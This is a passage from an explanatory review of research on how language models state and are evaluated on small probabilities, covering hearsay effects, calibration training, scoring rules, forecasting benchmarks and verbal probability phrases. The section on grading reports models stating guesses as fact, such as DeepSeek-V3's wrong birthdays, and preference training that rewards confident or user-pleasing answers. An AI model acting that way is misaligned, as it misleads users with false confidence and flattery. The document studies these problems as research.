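Whether someone asks related questions separately or together also matters. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sets out to test models on forecasting questions both ways. It checks whether two descriptions of the same event get the same probability, whether a full set of rival outcomes adds up to 100%, and whether a specific claim never gets a higher probability than a general one that includes it. These checks are easier to pass within a single chat, because the model can make its new numbers fit the earlier ones. A user who asks for the probabilities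 of extinction and survival in one chat, and gets 2% and 98%, has therefore learned little about whether 2% is a good estimate.

Some researchers try to bypass both the words and the token probabilities by training a small program, called a probe, to read beliefs from a model's internal activity. Small probabilities cause problems for this method too. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether the probabilities read this way for pairs of statements stayed within four mathematical limits, and at most 0.206% of the pairs met all four. One likely cause is that several of the limits were themselves small probabilities, so even a modest error was enough to exceed them.

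### How wording and format move the number

*Hearsay or Fact?* examines how a stated probability responds to new information. Jhang took 240 short descriptions of everyday scenes, each paired with a statement that might be true of the scene. For each pair, people had already written two extra sentences, one making the statement more likely and one making it less likely. A model gave a probability for the statement without either sentence and, in separate chats, with one of them. Jhang planned 23,400 such questions for 15 set-ups, which ranged from models with 4 billion parameters to commercial ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

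The study also varied the words introducing the extra sentence ("Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that") and the form of the model's answer. The model gave either a single probability or five possible probabilities with a weight for each, which Jhang then averaged.

In all 15 set-ups, the stated probability moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 points when the extra sentence was a plain fact and the model gave a single number. But in the two small models that Jhang ran locally, 16% to 29% of the extra sentences left the number unchanged. Rounding is one possible reason, since a small change disappears if both answers round to the same number.

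Putting "Someone said that" in front of the sentence reduced the average movement in 13 of the 15 set-ups, by 2.0 to 8.9 points, partly because some numbers moved the wrong way. For the small model OLMo-2, the share of these reversals rose from 16% to 22%. One scene described two college football players in the middle of a game, and the extra sentence claimed that the players were all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, gave the statement about the scene a probability of 80% before the extra sentence was added, 0% when the sentence stated the age as fact, and 100% when "someone said" it. The figure would have stayed at 80% if the model had disregarded the absurd rumour. Jhang suggests that models may have learned a habit of human conversation, in which "someone said so" can hint that the speaker doesn't believe it.

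This study can't show whether the models discounted hearsay by the right amount, because the people who wrote the extra sentences recorded only a direction, not a correct probability. A small discount is often sensible for everyday facts, which people usually report truthfully, but it would be a serious mistake for "someone said they saw a thylacine", because most such reports are false. The study doesn't cover claims of that kind.

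Asking for five weighted estimates made extreme answers less common in every set-up. The table gives the results for seven of these set-ups. "Extreme" means at most 5% or at least 95%, and "movement" is the average change in the right direction, in percentage points, after a plain fact is presented.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
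|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 38.8% | 22.5% | 26.6 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | 24.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |

The two small models at the top became much less responsive to evidence as they lost their extreme answers, so the five estimates may have just pulled all their answers towards the middle. The other models lost little or none of their responsiveness to evidence.

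Averaging needs care when a hypothesis is unlikely. Probabilities can't go below zero, so a spread of estimates around a low value mostly extends upwards and raises the average. One scene featured an older woman at a computer, and the extra sentence placed her at a counter in an Apple store. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave five estimates between 8% and 25%, with a weighted average of 17%. Gemma 4 26B gave the most weight to 15%, but also gave substantial weight to 35% and 55%, so its average was 32.5%.

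Sometimes that increase is right. Ord and colleagues' formula for doubtful arguments is also a weighted average, and it raises a tiny probability in the same way. But the increase is justified only if the weights are meaningful. OLMo-2's weights added up to roughly 1, as the instructions required, in fewer than 30% of its replies. A 20% estimate with an arbitrary weight of 0.1 would add 2 percentage points to a thylacine estimate.

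A simpler change is to have the model reason briefly before giving one number. In a smaller trial with 30 scenes, Jhang asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini for two to four sentences of reasoning first. The share of extreme answers fell from 13% to 9% for one and from 18% to 11% for the other, and both got slightly better at telling helpful from unhelpful evidence. Both are older models, and Jhang treats the result as exploratory.

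None of these results shows whether a model can distinguish a 1% chance from a 4% chance, because Jhang's extreme category includes both. A fall in extreme answers could mean that a model stopped giving 0% to things that were merely unlikely, or that it started giving 10% to things that should have been given 1%.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Developers judge models largely by their scores on standard tests, most of which mark each answer as right or wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this marking teaches models to guess. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, which is more than 0 however small p is. So a model that always guesses will score higher on average than one that knows the same things but admits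 when it is unsure.

DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Right-or-wrong grading can reward a model for stating such a guess as fact, even though a blind guess at a birthday has only about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

The same grading encourages dismissal when the question is about a fringe claim. If there is a 2% chance that thylacines still exist, a flat "No" earns 0.98 points on average. "Almost certainly not, though there is perhaps a 2% chance" can't earn more, and it may earn less if the marking program is designed for one-word answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues want the organisers of the main tests to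 change their scoring, because the many tests that reward guessing would outweigh a few extra ones that reward honesty.

Preference training can also affect the probability a chatbot states. People, or a model trained to imitate their choices, compare replies, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce more replies like the preferred ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that this rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct. It can also reward agreeing with the user. The effects on unlikely claims vary. If a user asks whether the thylacine survives, a rater who likes clear answers may prefer "No, they're extinct", while one who hopes it survives may prefer a long account of the sightings. Both raters choose a reply for how it reads, and a rater can't tell from one reply about one claim whether 2% was a better estimate than 10%.

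### Training that rewards accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward itself. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Usually the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Damani and colleagues also made the model state its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1, and used this reward:

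reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The part in brackets comes from the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that a model does best on average by stating its true credence. A correct answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q², so a fully confident answer (q = 1) scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

If an answer has probability p of being correct, its average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals p. That maximum is p². With q equal to p, an answer that has a 90% chance of being correct earns 0.81 on average, and one with a 50% chance earns 0.25. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating how likely that is.

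Not every proper scoring rule would work here. Damani and colleagues point out that adding a logarithmic score, which has no limit on its penalties, to the reward could encourage wrong answers. With natural logarithms, an honest 50% answer would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty is limited.

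They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares the trained model with the original and with a version trained on the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct, so lower is better.

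| Training | Correct, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Correct, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward removed nearly all the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other tests, training with the ordinary reward made calibration worse, while the new reward halved the original error to 0.21, which is still large. A separate program trained to judge the model's answers did almost as well, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, but it required running a second large model.

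Telling a model to think about its uncertainty helped much less than training it with the new reward. When Damani and colleagues gave the model trained with the ordinary reward the same instructions to analyse its doubts, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. The new reward also made the model's confidence in rival answers more consistent. Over repeated attempts at a HotpotQA question, its confidences in the different answers added up to roughly 100%, as they should, but on unfamiliar kinds of question they still added up to more than 100%.

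### What this training leaves open below 5%

These results provide little evidence about small probabilities. Damani and colleagues calculated calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands of confidence, which puts answers at 1% and 9% in the same band. The number also describes the model's confidence in its own answer. A confidence of 2% means the model's answer is probably wrong, which is different from a confident answer that a claim is 2% likely. On a yes-or-no question about the thylacine, a 2% chance of "Yes" would appear only as the remainder from 98% confidence in "No".

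The reward also does little to discourage rounding a small chance down to zero. With the Brier score, the average extra loss from stating the wrong number is the square of the error. If "No" has a 99% chance of being correct, a model that states 100% loses only 0.01², or 0.0001 points, per answer on average. A model that states 80% when the truth is 60% loses 400 times as much. Training will mostly correct the larger errors and could leave a flat denial almost unchanged.

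Another approach is to correct a model's stated probabilities afterwards, without changing the model. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, had pairs of AI agents solve mazes, with each agent seeing only part of the maze. When the agents told each other the probability that each move was correct, they often did no better than when they just named a move. They did consistently better after the researchers used past results to correct the stated probabilities.

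Shi and colleagues describe two typical distortions. A model's probabilities can be too close to 50% or too far from it, and they can also drift towards whatever the other party has just said. Leaving out the drift, their formula for the distorted number is

stated probability = ½ + c × (p − ½)

where p is the undistorted probability and c is 1 if there is no distortion. If c is 0.9, a 60% probability becomes 59%, which hardly anyone would notice. A 1% probability becomes 5.9%, nearly six times too high. If c is 1.02, the same 1% becomes 0.02%. A distortion too small to matter for ordinary questions can therefore turn a calibrated answer about the thylacine into either false balance or dismissal.

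In principle, such a distortion can be corrected at any probability level, as with the rain forecaster whose "75%" meant "certain". But someone first has to collect enough claims with the same stated probability and check which are true, and at 1% only about one claim in a hundred will be true.

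## Testing calibration when the events are rare

The usual check on stated probabilities is a reliability diagram. A researcher sorts a chatbot's claims into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of equal width (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), and checks which are true. For each bin, the diagram plots the share of true claims against the average stated probability. If the chatbot is perfectly calibrated, the points lie along the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means the claims in that bin were true more often than the chatbot said.

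Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number, the calibration error that Damani and colleagues reported for their models. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes the calculation:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of all claims in the bin) × |share true − average stated probability|

A bin from 0 to 10% is too wide for unlikely hypotheses. Suppose a chatbot gives 500 claims a probability of 0.1% and another 500 a probability of 5%, but 25 claims in the first group are true and none in the second. All 1,000 claims fall into the same bin, where the average stated probability is 2.55% and 2.5% of the claims are true. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.0005, which is nearly perfect, even though the claims at 0.1% were true 50 times as often as the chatbot said.

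Narrower bins, with boundaries at 0.3%, 1% and 3%, would expose the mistake. Dividing the observed frequency by the forecast probability, instead of subtracting, also helps, because a gap of 4.9 percentage points looks small on a diagram that runs from 0 to 100%. Weather forecasters have the same difficulty with record temperatures. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) notes that forecasts can be well calibrated overall and badly calibrated for extremes, and checks for this by dividing the number of events that happened by the number the forecasts implied. In the example above, the forecasts implied 0.5 true claims in the first group and there were 25, a ratio of 50.

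### How many claims a test needs

Narrow bins hold fewer claims, and few of those claims are true. Suppose a researcher checks 300 claims that a chatbot put at 0.1% and finds that all of them are false. This shows with 95% confidence only that the share of such claims that are true is below about 1%, ten times the stated figure. The calculation uses the rule of three, which sets the upper limit on an event's rate at about 3 ÷ n after n cases without the event. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, the researcher would need about 3,000 claims, all of them false.

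Telling two small rates apart also takes many claims. Suppose a chatbot gives each claim a 1% chance of being true, but the true rate is 2%. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of wrongly faulting a calibrated chatbot, needs about 980 claims. Of those, about 20 would be true, instead of the 10 implied by the chatbot's figure. With only 100 claims, there is a 40% chance that no more than one would be true, and the chatbot would look calibrated. Distinguishing a stated 0.1% from a true 0.2% takes about 9,900 claims.

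These figures assume that the claims are independent, but often they aren't. For example, asking which of 30 teams will win a championship produces 30 claims, most of them unlikely, but exactly one must come true.

*Winning by Peeking* (2026) examines a smaller sample of 178 settled contracts from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Sorted into ten bins by price, the contracts seemed to fit a well-known betting bias in which unlikely outcomes cost more than they should. Across the six bins up to 55%, prices implied 60 events, but 50 happened. However, some bins held as few as two contracts, and in the lowest bin events happened more often than prices implied. The paper concludes that the data are consistent with the bias but too few to establish it.

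### What the Brier and logarithmic scores reward

Scoring rules need no bins because they score each forecast separately. If q is the stated probability of a claim, its Brier score is (q − 1)² when the claim is true and q² when it is false. The logarithmic score, or log loss, is −ln(q) when the claim is true and −ln(1 − q) when it is false, measured in nats. Both are proper scoring rules, and lower scores are better.

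The Brier score and the log score differ greatly in how much they penalize errors near zero. If the true probability is p, the average extra loss from stating q instead is (p − q)² for the Brier score and p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) for the log score.

| True probability | Stated probability | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
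| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |

The Brier score, which Damani and colleagues used in training, barely penalizes a chatbot for confusing 1% with 0.1%, or either with zero. Even over 1,000 claims, confusing 1% with 0.1% would add only 0.081 to the total expected loss. Under the log score, stating 0.1% when the truth is 1% adds about 70% as much expected loss as stating 60% for a coin toss, and about twice as much as stating 1% when the truth is 0.1%.

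A developer who trains or ranks chatbots by log score therefore gives the largest possible penalty for dismissing a true claim. If a chatbot says 0% and the claim turns out to be true, its loss is infinite, no matter how good its other forecasts are.

Evaluators often avoid infinite values by limiting how extreme a probability can be. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) treated every probability below 1% as 1% and every probability above 99% as 99%. That did little harm there, because the right answers to the main questions were all between 10% and 90%. On a set of fringe claims, the same limit would erase the difference between a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance.

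A logarithmic score can also make forecasters avoid very low numbers. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for AI systems, and its *FutureEval spring results* compares two forecasters with a score of 100 × ln(one forecast ÷ the other) when the event happens. A bot that says 0.1% when its rival says 1% gains about 0.9 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 230 if it does, so the lower number improves its expected score only if the true chance is below about 0.4%. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses, reports that 47% of the 15 best prize-winning bots capped their forecasts at a minimum and maximum, compared with 29% of the bottom half of the winners. The review attributes this to the risk that a single misread question, answered with near certainty, can erase a season's gains. A cap is a crude version of Ord and colleagues' correction for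 flawed arguments, and it makes sense for a tournament about elections and company results. In a chatbot that answers questions about lake monsters, a cap would be the same mistake as giving every odd claim a minimum of 1%.

The choice of score can even reverse a ranking of models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of epidemic forecasts, found that more capable models looked better when the Brier score covered only one conventional threshold, but worse when the score also covered the upper tail, where unusually large outbreaks lie. The study recommends testing language models with either a score that covers the whole range of outcomes or Brier scores at several thresholds in the tail.

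Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, set out requirements for scoring estimates of very small probabilities. They wanted to estimate how often a language model will produce a particular rare output, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion times. Judging whether a claim is true is a different problem, but their requirements make sense for both. The score should be proper, penalize the same relative error about equally at every scale, and stay finite when the estimate is zero. It should also let the evaluator choose how much more to penalize understating a probability than overstating it.

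The Brier score fails the test of scale, and so does the log score, though less badly. Under the log score, the average penalty for a tenfold understatement is about 100 times smaller when the true probability is 0.01% than when it is 1%. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that meets all four requirements, at least approximately, but it weights each case by its true probability. They could calculate that probability for small models, but nobody can look it up for a question such as whether the thylacine survives.

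### Forecasting tests and the lowest bin

Questions about future events suit these tests because a model can't have memorized the answers. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 such questions and compared language models with members of the public and expert forecasters on 200 of them. Some questions come from prediction platforms and the rest from data such as share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in July 2026 that the accuracy of several AI systems is now statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The institute cautions that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Its announcement doesn't report calibration at low probabilities.

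Good results on ForecastBench are also weak evidence that a model can estimate a small probability unaided. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis on a forecasting forum, points out that forecasters see a recent market price for every question taken from a prediction platform. Half of these prices are within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 on its index when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, while always answering 50% scores 50. A user who asks a chatbot about a fringe claim rarely has a market price to give it.

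In the Metaculus tournament of early 2026, the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. On 99 questions, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the gap had been about 20 points. The 1.25-point gap is an average over questions of every kind, so a bot could score this close to the professionals and still be poor at telling a 1% chance from a 5% chance.

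Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, measured the calibration of 23 models by giving them news reports and market prices for 1,367 events, three quarters of them in sport, and asking for the probability of each possible outcome. GPT-5 had an expected calibration error of 0.042 and Claude Sonnet 4 one of 0.041, both better than the market's 0.069. Citing a reliability diagram, they say that in the lowest and highest of ten probability bins the best-calibrated model, OpenAI's o3, "almost always predicts correctly". That is encouraging, but "almost always" could describe a bin in which 1% of the events happened or one in which 5% did. Similarly, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) says, judging from plots, that its models "seem decently well-calibrated" for events with less than a 10% chance.

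The clearest figures for this range are less favourable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. The questions closed in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each model saw the question and the rules for settling it, then gave an answer and its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". The table shows the forecasts in the lowest of the ten bins.

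| Model | Forecasts from 0 to 10% | Average stated probability | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 5.4% | 19.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 38 | 4.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 3.9% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 4.8% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3.0% | 0% |

Claude's figures mean that 7 of 36 events happened, when its forecasts implied about 2. If the events were independent and Claude's probabilities were right, the chance of 7 or more would be about 0.3%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But 36 is a small sample, and the real rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. In the whole sample, 40% of events happened, and Qwen's "unlikely" events happened almost as often.

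GPT-5.2's numbers were probably its confidence in whichever answer it chose, rather than its confidence in "yes" as the question intended. They were at least 50 on 299 of the 300 questions. If they had been its confidence in "yes", it should have answered "yes" nearly every time and been right about 40% of the time, but it was right 65% of the time. Some of the other models may have done the same on some questions. Claude's row looks the most trustworthy because its forecasts were spread across all ten bins.

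Even that row may exaggerate how often a chatbot's "5%" is wrong in ordinary use. Claude's training data ended in April 2025, and it had no news from the months before the questions closed. People also tend to bet on questions whose outcome seems open, so an event that a model rates as unlikely is more likely to happen if it is on Kalshi. Questions about the Loch Ness monster aren't selected this way. Nel's result still shows that a low stated probability can be far too low, and that an overall score can hide the error, since Claude had the best ECE of the five models, at 0.120.

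### Claims that may never be resolved

Some claims will never be confirmed or refuted. Suppose a user asks whether a politician who died in a plane crash in the 1960s was murdered on a government's secret orders. The witnesses are dead, the wreckage is gone, and the files may be incomplete. A chatbot might reasonably say 2%, but researchers will never be able to include this claim in a reliability diagram, so they have to test something else.

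One substitute is to check whether a chatbot's probabilities agree with one another. Suppose the case for murder rests largely on a leaked memo. The chatbot gives a 10% chance that the memo is genuine, a 60% chance of murder if it is, and a 1% chance of murder if it is a forgery. Together, these imply a 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 6.9% chance of murder. If the chatbot gives 2% when asked directly for the probability of murder, at least one of its numbers must be wrong.

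Potash tested seven recent models in this way, using invented records such as inspection logs for which the right probabilities could be calculated. The models usually passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its opposite added up to 100%, but their direct answers agreed less well with the answers implied by their other probabilities. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, and much larger for some of the others. Within every model, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate. The least consistent answers were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as the most consistent ones, although Potash notes that part of this link is automatic, since two conflicting answers can't both be right.

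This kind of check doesn't require a known outcome, so researchers can use it on claims that nobody can settle yet. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies it to share prices several years ahead. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A chatbot that gives the murder theory 30% and an accident 70% is consistent, and so is one that gives 0% to every conspiracy theory and to all the evidence that might support one. The test also leaves out the cases that matter most here, because Potash kept only questions whose answers lay between 10% and 90%, on the grounds that consistency is trivially easy near 0 and 100%. That is true when consistency is measured in percentage points, but the gap between 2% and 6.9% is also less than 5 points, and it more than triples the estimate.

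Another substitute is a related question with a fixed date, such as "Will the archive release a document by 2030 that shows the crash was deliberate?" Researchers can score the answer, but it answers a different question. If there is a 2% chance that the crash was murder and, if it was, a 5% chance that such a document appears by 2030, the probability of the document appearing is only 0.1%. A chatbot could estimate this well from how rarely archives release anything important, and still be badly wrong about the chance of murder.

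Dated questions are also unrepresentative, because somebody has to care enough to write them and they need clear rules for deciding the answer. Those that settle soonest also provide most of the early results. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, observes in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the ForecastBench questions settled so far are mostly those with the shortest time horizons. A model could be well calibrated about next month's share prices but poorly calibrated about archives that open in 2050.

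The third option is to collect claims that experts once rejected and that have since been proved right or wrong. This comes closest to what users ask about, but the collection can easily be biased. People remember continental drift, which geologists rejected for decades before accepting it, and forget the many theories that stayed rejected. Suppose 1 in 100 rejected claims eventually proves right, and a researcher collects 50 that proved right and 50 that didn't. A chatbot that gives each of them 1% would be calibrated for rejected claims in general, but it would look 50 times too dismissive because half of the claims in this collection are true. The researcher could correct for this by counting each failed claim 99 times, but that requires knowing the real share of rejected claims that prove right, which is the base rate the chatbot is supposed to be estimating.

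The chatbot's training data will also include how the famous cases ended, and telling it to ignore those outcomes doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know an outcome. Using only claims settled after a model's training ended would avoid this problem, but not the selection bias. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that models predicted scientific advances too late, by a median of four months for one model and more than two years for another. A prediction can be too late only if the advance has happened, so this measure leaves out advances that people expected but that never came. The models may have been too pessimistic about science in general, or the successes may have come sooner than anyone had good reason to expect.

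A collection with the wrong mix of true and false claims can still test whether a chatbot ranks them correctly. If the failed claims are a fair sample of failures, adding more of them doesn't change how often a vindicated claim gets a higher probability than a failed one. A chatbot can also rank claims well when its calibration is very poor. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it settled only 9 (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%, but its estimates still helped rank the problems by how likely it was to solve them.

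## Words for low probability and how readers take them

Chatbots often express an estimate as a verbal probability, a phrase such as "unlikely" or "a small chance". Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, notes that speakers prefer to give probabilities in words, while listeners prefer to receive numbers. The words also hint at whether to expect the event, whether experts agree and how extreme the event is, so a reader can get the number about right and still be misled.

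### What official scales mean by "unlikely"

Several organisations have tried to fix the meaning of these phrases, and the table shows the low ends of three of their scales. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the first in its reports, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adapted the second from it. The third comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for American intelligence analysts. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) gives the ICD 203 range for "very unlikely" as 5–20%. The ICD 203 ranges don't overlap, so "unlikely" must start at 20% and "almost no chance" must end at 5%.

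| Phrase | IPCC | EFSA | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% | from 20% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–10% | 5–20% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | 1–5% | not used |
| Lowest phrase | "exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% | "almost impossible", 0–1% | "almost no chance", below 5% |

The same word can mean quite different things on these scales. The thylacine's chance of survival, roughly 0.1% to 2.5%, counts as "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, where the ranges for low-probability terms all start at zero. On EFSA's scale, "unlikely" means at least 10%, four times the highest thylacine estimate. Wintle and colleagues point out that the IPCC's overlapping ranges are hard to guess. A reader told that "likely" means more than 66% can't tell whether it stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins, or continues to 100%, as the IPCC intends.

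None of the scales goes far enough down for many fringe claims. The IPCC and EFSA both use a single phrase for everything below 1%, so a 1-in-200 chance and a 1-in-a-million chance get the same description.

Medicine has the opposite problem, because its risk words can refer to much lower probabilities than ordinary readers expect. Teigen describes one health authority's recommendation to call a risk "high" above 1% and "low" only below 0.01%. Students and even doctors thought "high risk" meant about 40–50% and "low risk" about 5–10%. Someone who reads "low risk" that way would overestimate a 1 in 10,000 risk by a factor of at least 500.

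### Putting the number where people will see it

Wintle and colleagues tested whether readers can learn an official scale as they go. They gave 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia, eight sentences from American intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". The participants gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the researchers compared each person's range with the official one:

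overlap = width of the part the two ranges share ÷ width of the span that covers both

For example, if a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points (5–15%) out of a total span of 19 (1–20%), so the overlap is 53%.

| How readers could learn the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
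| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| By clicking a link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| By moving the mouse over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| From brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. Fewer than half of the people with a link clicked it, and those who did used it for an average of two of the eight sentences. The mouse-over box did little better, even though the instructions mentioned it. A chatbot company that defined "unlikely" on a help page should therefore expect few users to benefit.

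Among people who saw the range in brackets, 18% of best estimates still fell outside it. Of the four phrases, people had the most trouble with "unlikely." Their best estimates for it averaged 29% in the sentences and 22% when the phrase appeared alone. Individual answers varied more for the two negative phrases, with a standard deviation of about 21 points for each, compared with 13 for each of the positive ones. One explanation the researchers offer is that people are more likely to notice events that happen than events that don't, so they get less practice judging unlikely ones.

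The meaning of a phrase like "unlikely" varies mostly between people. According to several reviews that van der Bles and colleagues cite, each person uses a phrase fairly consistently, although other studies contradict this. A chatbot could in principle learn what one regular user means by "unlikely", but it can't find a meaning that all its users share.

### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still direct attention to opposite outcomes. Psychologists call this property directionality. "There is a small chance that thylacines survive" points towards survival, and "It is unlikely that thylacines survive" points towards extinction. Teigen describes a test in which people are given such a sentence with "because" added and asked to finish it. They tend to follow "a small chance" with a reason in favour of survival, such as the remoteness of the south-west,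 and "unlikely" with a reason against it, such as the empty camera traps.

A phrase's directionality can change people's decisions. In an experiment by Teigen and Wibecke Brun, participants advised a patient about a controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain", although both phrases were meant to describe a probability of about 30–35%. Among those given only a number, 58% recommended it.

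*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 4,150 participants, on what else readers infer from probability phrases. In one, 301 British residents did four tasks. They translated a phrase into a percentage, and completed a forecast by choosing a reason for or against a flood. They also imagined a televised round table in which one climate scientist used the phrase about a 3°C rise, and judged whether that scientist agreed with the others. Finally, they looked at a graph of projected sea-level rise and picked an amount that fitted the phrase.

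| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against | Thought the scientist disagreed | Picked an amount outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 18.7% | 91% | 53% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 17.7% | 86% | 35% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 15.1% | 43% | 26% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 15.3% | 21% | 22% | 23% |

People gave "unlikely" the highest average probability of the four phrases, though the differences could have been due to chance. Yet "unlikely" also turned attention away from the event the most. When Juanchich and colleagues repeated the comparison with 481 people, "unlikely" was again rated slightly higher than "a small possibility", at 24% against 19%, and this difference was statistically significant. Replacing "unlikely" with "a small possibility" therefore doesn't simply make an event sound more probable.

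The table also shows that word order matters. "The likelihood is low" contains no negative word, but people treated it much like "unlikely". Teigen suggests that separating "small" or "low" from the noun emphasizes the smallness. "There is a small probability" was close to neutral, with 43% choosing a reason against, so it is a reasonable choice when a chatbot should avoid pushing the reader either way.

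### Why "unlikely" can sound like disagreement

Juanchich and colleagues explain the round-table result by pointing to everyday conversation, where people often use negative phrases to correct someone. In an earlier study, people tended to describe a 30% probability as "unlikely" when somebody else had just said 50%, and as "a chance" when somebody had said 10%. A listener who hears only that a scientist calls a 3°C rise "unlikely" may therefore assume that another expert has given a higher figure, even if all the scientist's colleagues agree.

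The effect also appeared when people read newspaper headlines instead of imagining a debate. In this experiment, 414 people estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with each forecast. They expected much more agreement when warming in Australia was described as "a small possibility" than when it was described as "unlikely". The difference was small for a forecast of reduced rainfall in Africa. They also thought the warming forecast rested on better evidence when it used the positive phrase.

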